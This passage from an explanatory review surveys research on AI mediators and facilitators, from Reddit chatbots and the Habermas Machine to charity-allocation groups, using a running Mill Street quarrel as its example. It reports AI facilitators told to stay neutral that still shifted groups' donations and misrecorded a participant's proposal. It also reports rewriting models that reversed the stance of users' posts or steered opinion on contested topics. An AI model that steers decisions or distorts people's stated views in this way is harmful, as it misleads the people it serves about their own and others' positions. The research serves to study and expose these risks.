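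Walter's measures of behaviour also showed no effect, but they are weaker evidence. So few people clicked through to contact their representative in Congress that the experiment could hardly have detected a difference. In the immigration experiment, participants divided a dollar with someone from the other side and gave away 20 to 25 cents on average, whichever of the three methods the researchers used. The experiment had no untreated group, so we can't tell whether all three methods changed the amount.

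Chatbots can change people's behaviour as well as their attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI did better than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at changing attitudes and at getting people to give real money to charity.

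But signing a petition takes one action, which someone can complete while the arguments are fresh. To become less toxic, Omar would have to hold back repeatedly over several weeks, each time just after somebody had annoyed him. The petition experiments also found that effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so a builder can't assume that the chatbot that produces the warmest survey answers will also lead users to post the fewest insults.

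On balance, the difference between attitudes and behaviour explains more of the gap than the difference between people. Fading probably contributes to the gap too, since an improvement that lasted only a few days would be hard to see in a four-week average. The experiments can't settle this because Foote and colleagues did not survey their participants' attitudes, and the other researchers did not track what their participants posted online. Stronger models may persuade better, but conversational ability does not seem to have been the main obstacle in the second wave, when many users talked openly with the chatbots and still behaved as before.

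If people have good intentions but struggle to act on them when provoked, they need help at that moment. Twitter's prompt to reconsider a reply appeared at that point and slightly reduced offensive replies. A private agent could ask Omar in advance what he wants to do the next time someone annoys him, then show him his answer when he starts typing an insult. Foote and colleagues suggest related ideas, such as asking users for commitments and sending follow-up messages, but their experiment tested only a single conversation.

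They also propose reversing bans for users who talk in good faith. That would give persistently hostile people a reason to take part, which the Reddit chatbots did not offer. It would also reward anyone who could fake regret, so moderators would do better to lift the ban temporarily and decide whether to make that permanent based on what the person posts next.

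## Mediating live between opponents and in groups

The Reddit chatbots heard only one side of each quarrel. An agent that talks to Dana and Omar together can find out what each of them wants and look for an arrangement they both prefer to more fighting. It can also fail in more ways, because each will notice how it treats the other. Researchers have tested such agents mainly in staged disputes and organised discussions that people had agreed to join, so most results are only indirect evidence about quarrels like the one over Mill Street.

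### What a mediator does in a dispute

A mediator usually deals with emotion first, because furious people bargain badly, but doesn't have to suppress it. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) cites a survey in which most professional mediators encouraged people to express emotion freely. It also cites work that treats emotion as a guide to the values a conflict threatens. Omar's anger, for example, may come less from Dana's question than from a fear of losing the shop.

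The mediator then tries to draw out each side's interests, the reasons behind its demands. Dana's and Omar's demands are incompatible, since Mill Street can't be both open and closed on Saturdays. But suppose Dana mainly wants somewhere for children to play in the morning, and Omar makes most of his sales after lunch. The mediator can then propose a trade, such as closing the street only until noon, in which each gives up the half of the day that matters less to them.

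Mediators disagree about that last step. Some help the parties communicate but leave them to find their own solution. Others suggest solutions, an approach called evaluative mediation. An agent that suggests solutions may get Dana and Omar to a deal faster, but it also decides which options they consider first.

### Comparing novice mediators with a language model

*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a role-played dispute between a buyer and a seller. The buyer has ordered a basketball jersey, believes the seller sent the wrong one and wants a refund. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has already posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies, and they can earn a bonus only if they reach an agreement.

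GPT-4 read 1,782 transcripts of this dispute, one exchange at a time, and rated from 1 to 10 how badly the parties needed a mediator. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended without agreement and 3.2 in disputes that ended with an agreement. They were also higher when the parties later reported more frustration. The ratings only partly forecast the outcome, because the averages include the final exchanges, when it is easy to see that talks are failing.

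The researchers also asked 106 people to compare an intervention by GPT-4 with one by a novice human mediator, without saying which was which. Of these, 71 chose GPT-4's and 35 chose the novice's. But the buyers and sellers never saw either message, so the comparison shows only what outsiders thought would work.

In a second study, 98 pairs of buyers and sellers argued live with a novice human mediator who could step in. When the mediator spoke, 81% of disputes ended in agreement, compared with 77% when the mediator stayed silent, not a significant difference. Mediators rated their own contribution more highly than the buyers and sellers did. The researchers then had GPT-4o mark the points where it would have spoken, and measured how closely each novice had matched it. The share of disputes that ended without agreement was 11% in the half with the closest match and 29% in the other half.

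Hale and colleagues conclude that novices get better results when they behave more like the model, but the way they measure timing allows another explanation. After each message, they take the difference between how many times the human has spoken so far and how many times the model would have, then add up these differences over the whole dispute. If the human speaks after message 3 and the model would have spoken after message 5, the distance is 2. If the human never speaks and the model wouldn't have either, the distance is 0, a perfect match. Calm disputes would therefore tend to produce close matches and also to end well, whoever was mediating.

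A second measure avoids part of this problem. It leaves out disputes in which the novice said nothing and compares the purpose of each message, such as clearing up a misunderstanding or breaking a deadlock. Novices whose purposes matched the model's had significantly fewer failed disputes. This is better evidence for the model's judgement, but it is still only a correlation, because some disputes may have been easier both to read and to resolve.

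### An AI mediator against a novice and no mediator

Hale and Gratch then put an AI mediator into the live dispute. They recruited 164 people to play the seller and randomly assigned each an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. GPT-4o always played the buyer, because the researchers wanted disputes heated enough to need mediation. After every message, GPT-5 mini rated the need to step in from 1 to 10, and GPT-5 wrote an intervention if the score was above 7. The human mediators worked from nearly the same instructions.

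Both kinds of mediator could see how the buyer and the seller had each divided 100 points among the issues, so neither had to find out what each side cared about. In a real quarrel, that could be most of the work. If Omar has told nobody when his shop is busiest, the agent has to gain enough of his trust to find out, even though he has just called someone an idiot.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement | Interventions per dispute | Opportunities to speak used to suggest a trade |
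|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% | 7.1 | 38% |
| Novice human | 50 | 58% | 6.2 | 7% |
| None | 59 | 54% | – | – |

The AI mediator calmed the sellers. GPT-4.1 scored the emotions in each message. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined score for anger, fear and sadness fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator intervened to 0.18 just after. The score did not change significantly when human mediators intervened.

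Since the AI stepped in at heated moments, tempers might have cooled anyway. To check, the researchers had GPT-5 mini mark the points in unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in, and found no significant drop there. This makes the result more convincing than a before-and-after comparison alone, but the scores are less reliable. When people rated a sample of the messages, their ratings correlated moderately with GPT-4.1's on anger (0.58) but hardly at all on sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03).

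Calmer sellers were not clearly more likely to settle. The AI-mediated disputes failed 7 percentage points less often than the unmediated ones, but the groups were so small that the margin of error is about 18 points either way. There may have been no benefit, or the experiment may have missed a useful one.

### Whether the mediator found better deals

Deals also differ in how much the two sides gain together. Suppose a seller gives 60 points to having the buyer's bad review removed and only 10 to avoiding a refund. GPT-4o's buyer gave 57 points to getting the refund and 14 to keeping the review up. If the seller pays the full refund and the buyer removes the review, the buyer gains 57 points and the seller gains 60, which is 117 together. If the seller refuses the refund and the review stays up, they gain only 24 together.

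Hale and Gratch measured the room for such trades with this formula, where B and S are the lists of points that the buyer and seller gave to the four issues:

integrative potential = 1 − (B · S) ÷ (|B| × |S|)

The result is 0 when both sides have the same priorities, and it rises the more their priorities differ. If the seller above splits the other 30 points evenly between the remaining two issues, the result is about 0.54. For a seller with the average priorities in the experiment, it is about 0.08, because both sides cared most about the refund.

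Disputes with an AI mediator did increasingly better than those with a human one as the room for trades grew. This effect was significant for the seller's points but not for the buyer's, and it narrowly missed significance for their combined total (p = 0.056). Because a failed dispute scored zero, these totals reflect both how good the deals were and how likely the two sides were to reach one. The result is promising but needs a larger experiment.

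The messages suggest why an AI mediator might help. One novice told the parties that both would "have to make some compromises", whereas the AI proposed specific packages, such as a return for a full refund with the buyer paying the postage. It also proposed a 20% store credit, which was not among the issues in dispute. Hale and Gratch note that this puts language models closer to evaluative mediation. A builder who wants the parties to find their own solution will have to instruct the model not to propose one.

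It is unclear how well these results would carry over to disputes between two humans. About one dispute in five failed in the earlier transcripts of human pairs, compared with roughly half here, so GPT-4o may have yielded less as a buyer than most people would. Sellers also learned only afterwards which other participants were AI. The human mediators were paid crowdworkers, so the experiment does not show that AI can match a trained professional.

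### How readers see the mediator

When an agent mediates in a public thread, bystanders read the exchange too. *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) describes an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which American participants read polarised threads with comments from mediator bots. The bots used the five conflict-management styles from the Thomas-Kilmann model.

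The smoothing style was three times as likely to depolarise readers as having no mediator. The confronting and compromising styles did poorly at this. But readers who saw the compromising bot were 22% more likely to believe the debaters could reach a consensus than readers who saw no mediator. A mediator can therefore depolarise readers without making the quarrel look more solvable, and vice versa.

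"Depolarise" here refers to the readers' own opinions. The more cooperative bots also scored higher for the strength of their arguments, which suggests that the gentle tone made them more persuasive. An operator who only wants a smoothing mediator to calm Dana and Omar may therefore also shift what the neighbours think about the closure. The experiment can't show whether the mediator would calm the people arguing, because its participants were only reading.

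In a survey reported in *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, outsiders read an invented quarrel followed by a facilitator's message, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. The wording was identical, but people rated the facilitator as less warm and less competent when it was labelled as an AI. Those who had already seen the AI facilitator were less averse to it, so some of this aversion may fade with use.

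Of ten kinds of message, participants consistently preferred those that validated emotions, built bridges between the two sides or encouraged perspective-taking. They gave the lowest ratings to messages about what other people do or what the community expects. But the messages bystanders like best may not be the ones that change the behaviour of the person addressed. In the experiment by Bär and colleagues, only a scripted warning significantly reduced later hateful posts, so the low ratings may not be a reason to avoid reminding people of the rules.

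### Scoring mediators on real flame wars

Li and colleagues tested models on real quarrels instead of staged ones. They collected 1,834 Reddit posts from communities that ChatGPT had identified as contentious. Gemini 2.5 rated how likely each post's comments were to contain a flame war, and the researchers kept posts that scored at least 7 out of 10. Gemini also identified the two users who fought most in each thread. The researchers kept every branch in which both appeared, because other people's replies often fed the quarrel. This left 737 threads on subjects ranging from sports to religion.

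Li and colleagues gave each model two tasks. In the judgment task, it had to identify unfair claims, emotional triggers and the points where the quarrel escalated. In the steering task, it wrote a message to calm the quarrel and direct the users back to what they disagreed about. Steering here means guiding the conversation, not changing people's opinions. Separating the tasks is useful because a model that hasn't understood the dispute can still write a soothing message, such as "Let's all respect each other," that would fit the Mill Street thread or any other.

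To score the results, three large models generated principles for good mediation in each thread. GPT-4.1 merged their lists, and three people checked and edited them. For the Mill Street thread, one principle might be to acknowledge the cost to Omar's shop without treating Dana as naive. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, then scored each mediation from 1 to 10.

All twelve models averaged between 7.81 and 8.41. Commercial models scored higher as a group, and Li and colleagues conclude that they clearly outperformed open ones. But GPT-5 averaged 8.21, the same as Qwen3-4B, an open model with only 4 billion parameters, and slightly less than the 8-billion-parameter version. Either the tasks were too easy to separate strong models from weak ones or the judge could not detect the difference, so the ranking is a poor basis for choosing a mediator.

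The drop in toxicity among simulated users is even harder to interpret, because the researchers compare six mediator models only with each other and give no scores for the original threads. They also name Qwen3-4B as the simulator in one part of the paper and Llama 3 8B in another.

Compared with human mediators, the models wrote much longer messages that were harder to read, asked fewer questions and addressed people as "you" less often. The human messages came from a different collection of Reddit threads, so the threads may explain some of the difference. Still, mediators learn what people want by asking questions, and an agent can be told to ask more. In the jersey dispute, GPT-5 asked for clarification more often than the novices did.

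### Asking questions in divided groups

A group facilitator has to draw out more people and can't build everything around one trade. The D-Agree trial tested whether a simple agent that asks questions could help people from ethnic groups with a long history of violence between them. In May and June 2022, researchers put 128 Afghans in 32 online text discussions. Each group of four had two Pashtuns and two people who were either Tajik or Hazara. Participants were anonymous, but their screen names showed their ethnicity.

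Each group first spent two hours on a proposal for Afghanistan's frozen assets, then three days on a plan for upgrading informal settlements. In 24 of the groups, an agent posted as "AI facilitator" about once for every three comments. The D-Agree platform sorted comments into issues, ideas, and arguments for and against, and the agent used these categories to choose a question. If somebody suggested cultural exchange programmes, it might post, "What are the merits of this idea?" The agent followed predefined rules, so it was much simpler than a large language model.

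The researchers measured prejudice and anxiety but not empathy. For prejudice, they asked participants to choose the closest relationship they would accept with a member of the other ethnic group, on a seven-step scale from marriage to exclusion from the country. For anxiety, they asked participants how they would feel as the only member of their own group in a discussion, for example how relaxed or nervous and how open or defensive.

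By the end, prejudice had fallen by 0.22 SD and anxiety by 0.38 SD in the groups with an agent (again, the SD is of how much people changed). In the groups without an agent, prejudice rose slightly and anxiety stayed level, with no significant change in either. For both measures, the change differed significantly between the groups with and without an agent.

That is encouraging, given that contact between groups can easily make relations worse, but the comparison is weak. Only eight groups had no agent, and the analysis treated their 32 members as independent, although one friendly or bad-tempered discussion would affect all four people in it. Participants with an agent also appear to have started with more prejudice (by 0.33 SD) and more anxiety (by 0.27 SD). Those differences were not statistically significant, but they were large enough that regression to the mean could explain part of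 the improvement.

The agent's exact questions seem to have mattered little. One version mostly asked for ideas and another mostly raised problems, but the researchers found no difference in participants' prejudice or anxiety between the two. In the three-day discussion, people who had any version of the agent contributed an average of 26 ideas, compared with 20 for those without it. The agent may have helped by keeping everyone working on the shared task, one of the conditions under which contact between groups tends to go well.

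The researchers had also chosen people likely to get along as equals. All were aged 23 to 37, had a university degree and spoke English. They had a joint task and were not already quarrelling. The nearest equivalent in the town would be a workshop where residents had volunteered to draft a plan for the future of Mill Street together, not the thread in which Dana and Omar are trading insults.

### The Habermas Machine

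The best-known AI mediator for groups keeps the participants apart. Researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, built the Habermas Machine to write statements that people with different views could all endorse. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

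1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes many candidate group statements based on those opinions.
3. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each person would rank the candidates, judging by what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the statements that did best.
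5. The members rank these statements themselves and write critiques of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to write and select revised statements, the members rank those too, and finally they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The process took about 15 minutes per question. The researchers had trained the first model on statements that participants rated highly, and the reward model on participants' actual rankings. When they removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the predicted election contributed most to the statements' popularity. Although the reward model was small and dated, it predicted preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model because it was trained for this task.

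The rule for combining rankings also affects who gets their way. Suppose five residents of the town rank three statements: close Mill Street all day every Saturday, close it only on Saturday mornings, or never close it. Three residents rank them in that order, and the other two rank them in reverse. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Closing all day beats each alternative by three votes to two, so it wins, even though two residents rank it last. Under a rule that protected the least satisfied person, closing only in the mornings would win, because nobody ranks it last.

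An earlier version of the system tried rules of that second kind, which require comparing how strongly different people feel. Such comparisons are questionable and might reward anyone who exaggerates. Tessler and colleagues point out that operators can see and adjust the rule, for example to give a minority more weight. That is an advantage over asking a chatbot to be fair, but it also lets operators influence the result.

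### What the Habermas Machine achieved

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the main experiments, which had 5,734 participants. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements. The AI was therefore only modestly better in quality, but it was much faster, taking seconds when human mediators took several minutes.

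Participants approved of the statements more after they were revised in response to the critiques, even when the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had put in. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, but the revised statements gave the minority more than its proportional weight. So in practice, unlike in the Mill Street example, the majority did not simply win, perhaps because the system's candidate statements already blended several people's views.

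Group members' opinions on the issues were also closer together afterwards. Participants reported learning about other views and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. But they did not talk to each other, so they had little chance to build trust. Tessler and colleagues accept that the format may lack the empathy and reciprocity of an in-person conversation, and that a policy may be harder to carry out if its supporters don't trust each other.

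Keeping Dana and Omar apart would at least stop the insults. Each could write to the agent without having to answer the other, and the agent could draft a statement for both to criticise. This might suit the town's decision about the street, but it would help less with the argument under the bin post, where they still have to deal with each other.

Stanford's Digital Economy Lab describes a way to combine the two approaches. In Dynamic Deliberation, the subject of the working paper *Beyond Moderation*, people talk to each other in rounds. Between rounds, the AI writes consensus statements for them to vote on and suggests what to discuss next, so they can refine and extend what they are beginning to agree on. These conversations were more nuanced, and participants preferred them and their outcomes. The effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views.

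Those results are useful for an agent that mainly helps a group reach a decision, but they are less informative about hostility. Choosing the topics also gives the AI considerable influence. If each new round focuses on the areas of growing agreement, the group may never get back to the rent, because residents disagree about it most.

### Agreement and understanding

This is one version of a broader objection to mediators that optimise for agreement. Zaghouani summarises several critics of the Habermas Machine. One, Volpe, argues that Habermas himself never wanted people to organise deliberation around reaching a consensus. Others object that a system's training data, goals and voting rules already contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. The practical worry is that a group will end up with a statement everyone can accept because it leaves out the conflict and the stories and emotions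 that explain why people care.

The statement "We all want a lively street where families and shops can thrive" would probably do well in a vote on Mill Street, but Dana and Omar could both endorse it on the first day of their quarrel without having learned anything about each other. Simulated disputes show a similar pattern of shallow agreement. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* reports that 88% of disputes between accommodating simulated parties ended in agreement, but the parties' satisfaction was low. The paper describes the result as surface-level consensus that may not last.

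Tessler and colleagues do not answer these critics by name, but they defend a broader idea of common ground. To them, it is what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which need not be what they deeply believe. A statement can therefore record both where the group agrees and where it disagrees. It can also set the agenda for the next discussion, and people can accept the process as fair without liking the result. The AI's statements are proposals for participants to criticise, approve or reject. Tessler and colleagues write that the aim should never be to force opinions together.

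This is a good answer to the claim that an AI mediator must hide disagreement, but a weaker defence of the system Tessler and colleagues tested, which wrote statements of shared belief and selected among them by predicted approval. That rule could select a frank account of a disagreement, since both sides might endorse it, but it doesn't favour such an account over a pleasant generality. Tessler and colleagues warn that in larger groups, optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. They also acknowledge that the system assumes people give their opinions sincerely.

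Some tests of mediators build in the same preference for agreement. In *PROMEDIATE*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) had language models play both the parties and the mediator in group negotiations, and judged the mediator largely by how much consensus grew. In the hardest negotiations, consensus grew by 10.7 percentage points with a mediator designed to be socially intelligent and by 7.0 with a generic one. The consensus score averages five things, including whether the parties understand the problem in the same way and whether they accept the same terms. A group that accepted a deal without a shared understanding of the problem could therefore score the same as one that had that understanding but refused the deal.

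A builder can change what the system rewards. Zaghouani proposes choosing statements by a combined score:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the statement reflects the main groups of opinions, diversity measures how well it reflects minority views, and erasure measures how far it leaves out important criticisms. The operator sets the weights α, β, γ and δ, preferably with the participants. Suppose the bland statement about a lively street has an endorsement of 0.9 and an erasure of 0.8, while one that mentions the rent has 0.7 and 0.1. If we ignore coverage and diversity and set α to 1, the bland statement scores higher when δ, the weight on erasure, is 0, but the one that mentions the rent scores higher once δ is above about 0.29.

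Zaghouani's proposal still needs testing. It relies on software that measures how similar two texts are, which might give a statement credit for mentioning the rent even if the statement dismissed the problem. As further safeguards, each statement would have to name an unresolved conflict of values, and only people could approve the final version. Participants could also see which comments had influenced each part of the text and challenge any part that misrepresented them.

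An agent can also aim to broaden a discussion instead of seeking agreement. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a bot that joins a group chat and adds arguments nobody has raised. It widened the range of arguments even when people knew it was an AI. Such a bot could bring up the rent if Omar had left in disgust. But it might also restart a quarrel that was cooling, so it is better suited to a planned debate than to a flame war.

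For the Mill Street thread, the agent could write that residents want a safe place for children and thriving shops, but disagree about whether closing the street after noon is worth the lost trade. Before posting this, the agent should ask Dana and Omar separately whether it states their view fairly. To find out whether they understand each other, the operator could ask Dana to explain Omar's objection and Omar to say whether she got it right, then swap their roles. Both could pass this test and still vote differently on the closure.

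## How a neutral agent can shift opinions and decisions

Even if Dana and Omar both approve the agent's summary, the agent can influence what the town decides. It chooses which proposals to repeat, how to reword an angry message and whom to ask to calm down. Any of these choices can favour one side, even if the operator has no view on Mill Street. The most direct evidence comes from groups dividing real money among charities.

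### Dividing money among charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 879 people, in groups of three, helped decide how to donate $7,200 to nine charities. In each of three rounds, participants privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed the split for five minutes in a text chat, and then privately divided the budget again. The more closely a group agreed at the end, the more its choices counted towards the real donation.

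The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators built on three models. The second, with 675 people, is more informative because every group also had a round without a facilitator. In the other two rounds, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played one of two facilitators. One summarised the discussion, while the other looked for common problems, such as agreement without reasons, and usually responded with a question. The researchers instructed both to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own.

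Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the questioner. The facilitators had little room to improve agreement, since at least half of the discussions without one already ended in complete agreement.

Córdova and colleagues gave their groups a harder task, in which members had to pool scattered information to find the best job candidate. With AI facilitation, the share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate rose from 33% to 57%. That task had a correct answer, but decisions about Mill Street or how to divide money between orphans and oceans do not. If a facilitator shifts a decision like these, nobody can defend the shift as correcting a mistake.

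Facilitation seemed to shift some decisions about the charities. The Global Fund for Women's share of a round's budget was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioner than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. A charity that would otherwise get a third of the budget would lose about a sixth of its money if its share fell by 5.5 points. An operator who monitored only how well groups agreed would not have noticed these shifts.

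### How repetition could cause the shift

Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators shift decisions by repeating and formalising unusual proposals. People tend to judge a number relative to one they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. A proposal may also seem more legitimate when a neutral party restates it.

One published transcript shows how this could happen. Three participants are dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. The first suggests 40% for each animal charity and 20% for the orphans. Another has given 50% to each animal charity and nothing to the orphans, but adds, "I can definitely change". The facilitator mentions this 50/50/0 split in each of its next five messages, and in the fifth announces it as the group's final decision. The group might have chosen it anyway, since all three participants preferred animals from the start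 and the facilitator asks twice whether anyone wants to give the orphans something. But a split that one participant was willing to change had become the default, and anyone who wanted to give the orphans money had to argue for it.

In another transcript, the facilitator, running on GPT-5 mini, averages the group's proposals incorrectly. A participant types "40-40-20" and explains that the 20 is for the rainforest charity, but the facilitator records 40 for that charity. It therefore proposes giving the charity 21%, when the correct average was 14%. The discussion ends four seconds later, before anyone can object.

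Repetition would help explain why the shifts tended to be larger for charities that people disagreed about. It would not explain why the women's charity lost money, because unusually high and low proposals should roughly cancel out unless most of them were low. The charity also lost more with the facilitator that asked questions than with the one whose job was to summarise. Perhaps asking people for reasons favours causes that are easy to defend in a sentence, but the experiment did not test this.

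The finding is also uncertain. Parisi and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not choose the sample size for it. With nine charities and two facilitators, one of the 18 comparisons could easily be significant by chance. The reported p-value for the women's charity is below 0.001, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation. But only about 75 groups discussed each charity under each condition. The comparison also uses people's final allocations, not how much they changed during the discussion, so part of the gap may have existed before anyone spoke. And if the test treated the three members of a group as independent, the result is less certain than reported.

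The evidence for a shift in the first study is weaker. Its groups with Gemini gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups without a facilitator, but the groups without a facilitator were in the second study. Overall, the results give operators a good reason to check what groups decide, but operators can't use them to predict which way another agent would push a different group.

### The illusion of inclusion

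Participants significantly preferred having a facilitator. The most common reason was the recaps for the summariser and the questions for the questioner. Many said that the facilitator had included everyone, which was the second most common reason for both.

The other measures don't show more inclusion. After each round, participants rated how heard and understood they felt, and the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either one. Facilitation did not make participation more equal either. The variance in the number of messages that group members sent was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the questioner. The questioner had diagnosed uneven participation 277 times over 225 discussions. The facilitators also wrote a lot. The summariser averaged 186 words per discussion, while the three participants together averaged 128.

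Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. The term may be slightly too strong, because counting messages is a crude way to measure inclusion. A quiet person whose only point reaches the summary may have more influence than before. Ratings of feeling heard were also already so high without a facilitator that they had little room to rise. Still, people cited inclusion as a reason for their preference even though neither measure had improved, so an operator shouldn't treat people's belief that everyone was heard as proof.

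A facilitator can draw quieter people into a discussion and still make little difference to the outcome. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, an experiment with 281 groups, a GPT-4o facilitator increased the participation of the least engaged members, and the groups shared more information. But facilitation had no significant effect on the final decision.

Parisi and colleagues also write that participants trusted the process more when a facilitator was present, but they list no survey question about trust. They have better evidence that people who cared more about how the money was divided were less likely to prefer discussing it without a facilitator (a correlation of −0.32). If the same is true in the town, the residents with the most to lose from a shift, such as Omar, may be the most willing to accept an agent.

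### Rewriting that changes the message

An agent that suggests gentler wording can change a discussion one message at a time. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve social media posts, or to write posts from one-sentence arguments, on 13 contested topics. They told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored the stance of the original and new versions from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

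For almost every combination of model and topic, the rewriting pushed opinions in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The main analysis leaves out posts that ended up on the opposite side, because users would be unlikely to publish them. However, a user in a hurry might not notice such a reversal. The table shows how often reversals occurred with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test.

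| Topic | Gemma: supporters' posts reversed | Gemma: opponents' posts reversed | Luna: supporters' posts reversed | Luna: opponents' posts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 61% | 0.9% | 19% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6% | 57% | 0.6% | 15% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 32% | 0.6% | 21% |
| Death penalty | 22% | 0.3% | 11% | 2% |
| Atheism | 19% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

Luna reversed far fewer posts on most topics, but its errors were still lopsided. Some reversals came from missed sarcasm. For example, one post called cracking summer ice "SO ALARMING" and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and another small model rewrote it as a sincere warning with the hashtag #ClimateAction.

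The classifiers also make mistakes. They matched human labels for 82% to 93% of the original texts, depending on the topic, and may label any upbeat post as supportive. Gemma made posts more favourable to both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, which looks more like a tendency towards positive wording than a political bias. This tendency can't explain why the models made supporters of the death penalty sound like opponents, but it is a particular concern for de-escalation because agents are often meant to produce positive wording. Suppose Omar writes, "This plan will finish my shop", and the agent suggests, "I'd love a plan that works for shops too." The suggestion is friendlier, but it turns an objection to the plan into conditional support.

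A model's stated opinion on a topic poorly predicts which way it will shift posts about that topic. Models that spoke more favourably about a topic tended to shift posts in its favour, but the correlation was only moderate (0.41). The models spoke favourably of atheism, for example, but tended to shift posts against it.

The prompts asked the models to improve posts or make them more engaging or polished, not calmer, so a de-escalation agent might distort opinions more or less than these models did. In the gun conversations, Argyle and colleagues found no evidence that rewording changed anyone's views on policy, but they studied single chats, and a small bias could build up over many.

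### How a small bias could grow

Tsirtsis and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how this could happen. In each round, people combine the opinion they started with and the opinions they see around them, which the AI has already altered:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

yⱼ(t) = m xⱼ(t) + (1 − m) ν

The symbols mean the following:

- xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, and xᵢ(0) is the opinion they started with.
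- λᵢ (lambda) is the weight that person i keeps giving to that first opinion. The rest, 1 − λᵢ, goes to other people.
- Wᵢⱼ is person j's share of the influence that others have on person i. These shares add up to 1, and Σⱼ means adding up over everyone who influences i.
- yⱼ(t) is person j's opinion as others see it, after the AI has rewritten the message.
- m is the weight that the rewritten message gives to the original opinion.
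- ν (nu) is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that it leaves unchanged. It pulls every other opinion towards this point.

Let 0 mean keeping Mill Street open and 1 mean closing it every Saturday. Suppose everyone in town starts at 0.5 and has a λ of 0.2, and every message passes through an agent with m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. The first rewrite turns 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, a shift of 0.03 that hardly anyone would notice.

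After reading these messages, everyone moves to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. In the next round, the agent starts from 0.524 and pushes the messages to about 0.552, so opinions rise to 0.541, and then to 0.554 in the round after that. They stop rising when another round would leave them unchanged:

x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08)

This gives x = 0.164 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.586. Opinions have moved by 0.086, nearly three times as far as one rewrite moved a message.

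This amplification depends on how strongly people hold on to their first opinion. If everyone has the same λ, the final shift equals the shift from one rewrite multiplied by:

(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With m = 0.9, this factor is above 1 only if λ is below about 0.47. If people give their first opinion a weight of 0.6, the final shift is 0.019, less than the effect of a single rewrite.

The example also assumes that the agent rewrites every message with the same bias in every round, that readers take each message at face value instead of discounting it because software polished it, and that no outside event pulls opinion back. When people start with different opinions, the formula for the average shift also assumes that nobody influences others more than others influence them.

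Simulations relaxed some of these assumptions. They used a real network of about 81,000 Twitter accounts, let λ vary between users and applied Gemma's measured bias to only some of their messages. With 60% of users relying on the AI, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single rewrite. But the simulated users followed the same equation, so the result doesn't show that real people would react this way.

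A λ of 0.2 seems far too low for people in the middle of an argument, since few participants changed their stance even in the organised discussions that Huq and colleagues ran. The model is more plausible for people who have no firm view and read a forum for months. Omar probably wouldn't drift towards supporting the street closure, but his neighbours might, and they could outvote him.

### Carrying a chatbot's influence into the next conversation

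A private agent could also affect how someone behaves when they return to the group. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people chat for about five minutes with a GPT-3.5 chatbot about whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. The chatbot always disagreed with some participants, always agreed with others, and gave a third group arguments on both sides. Participants then discussed the same question with a person who was secretly following a script. The person disagreed at first and gradually moved towards consensus.

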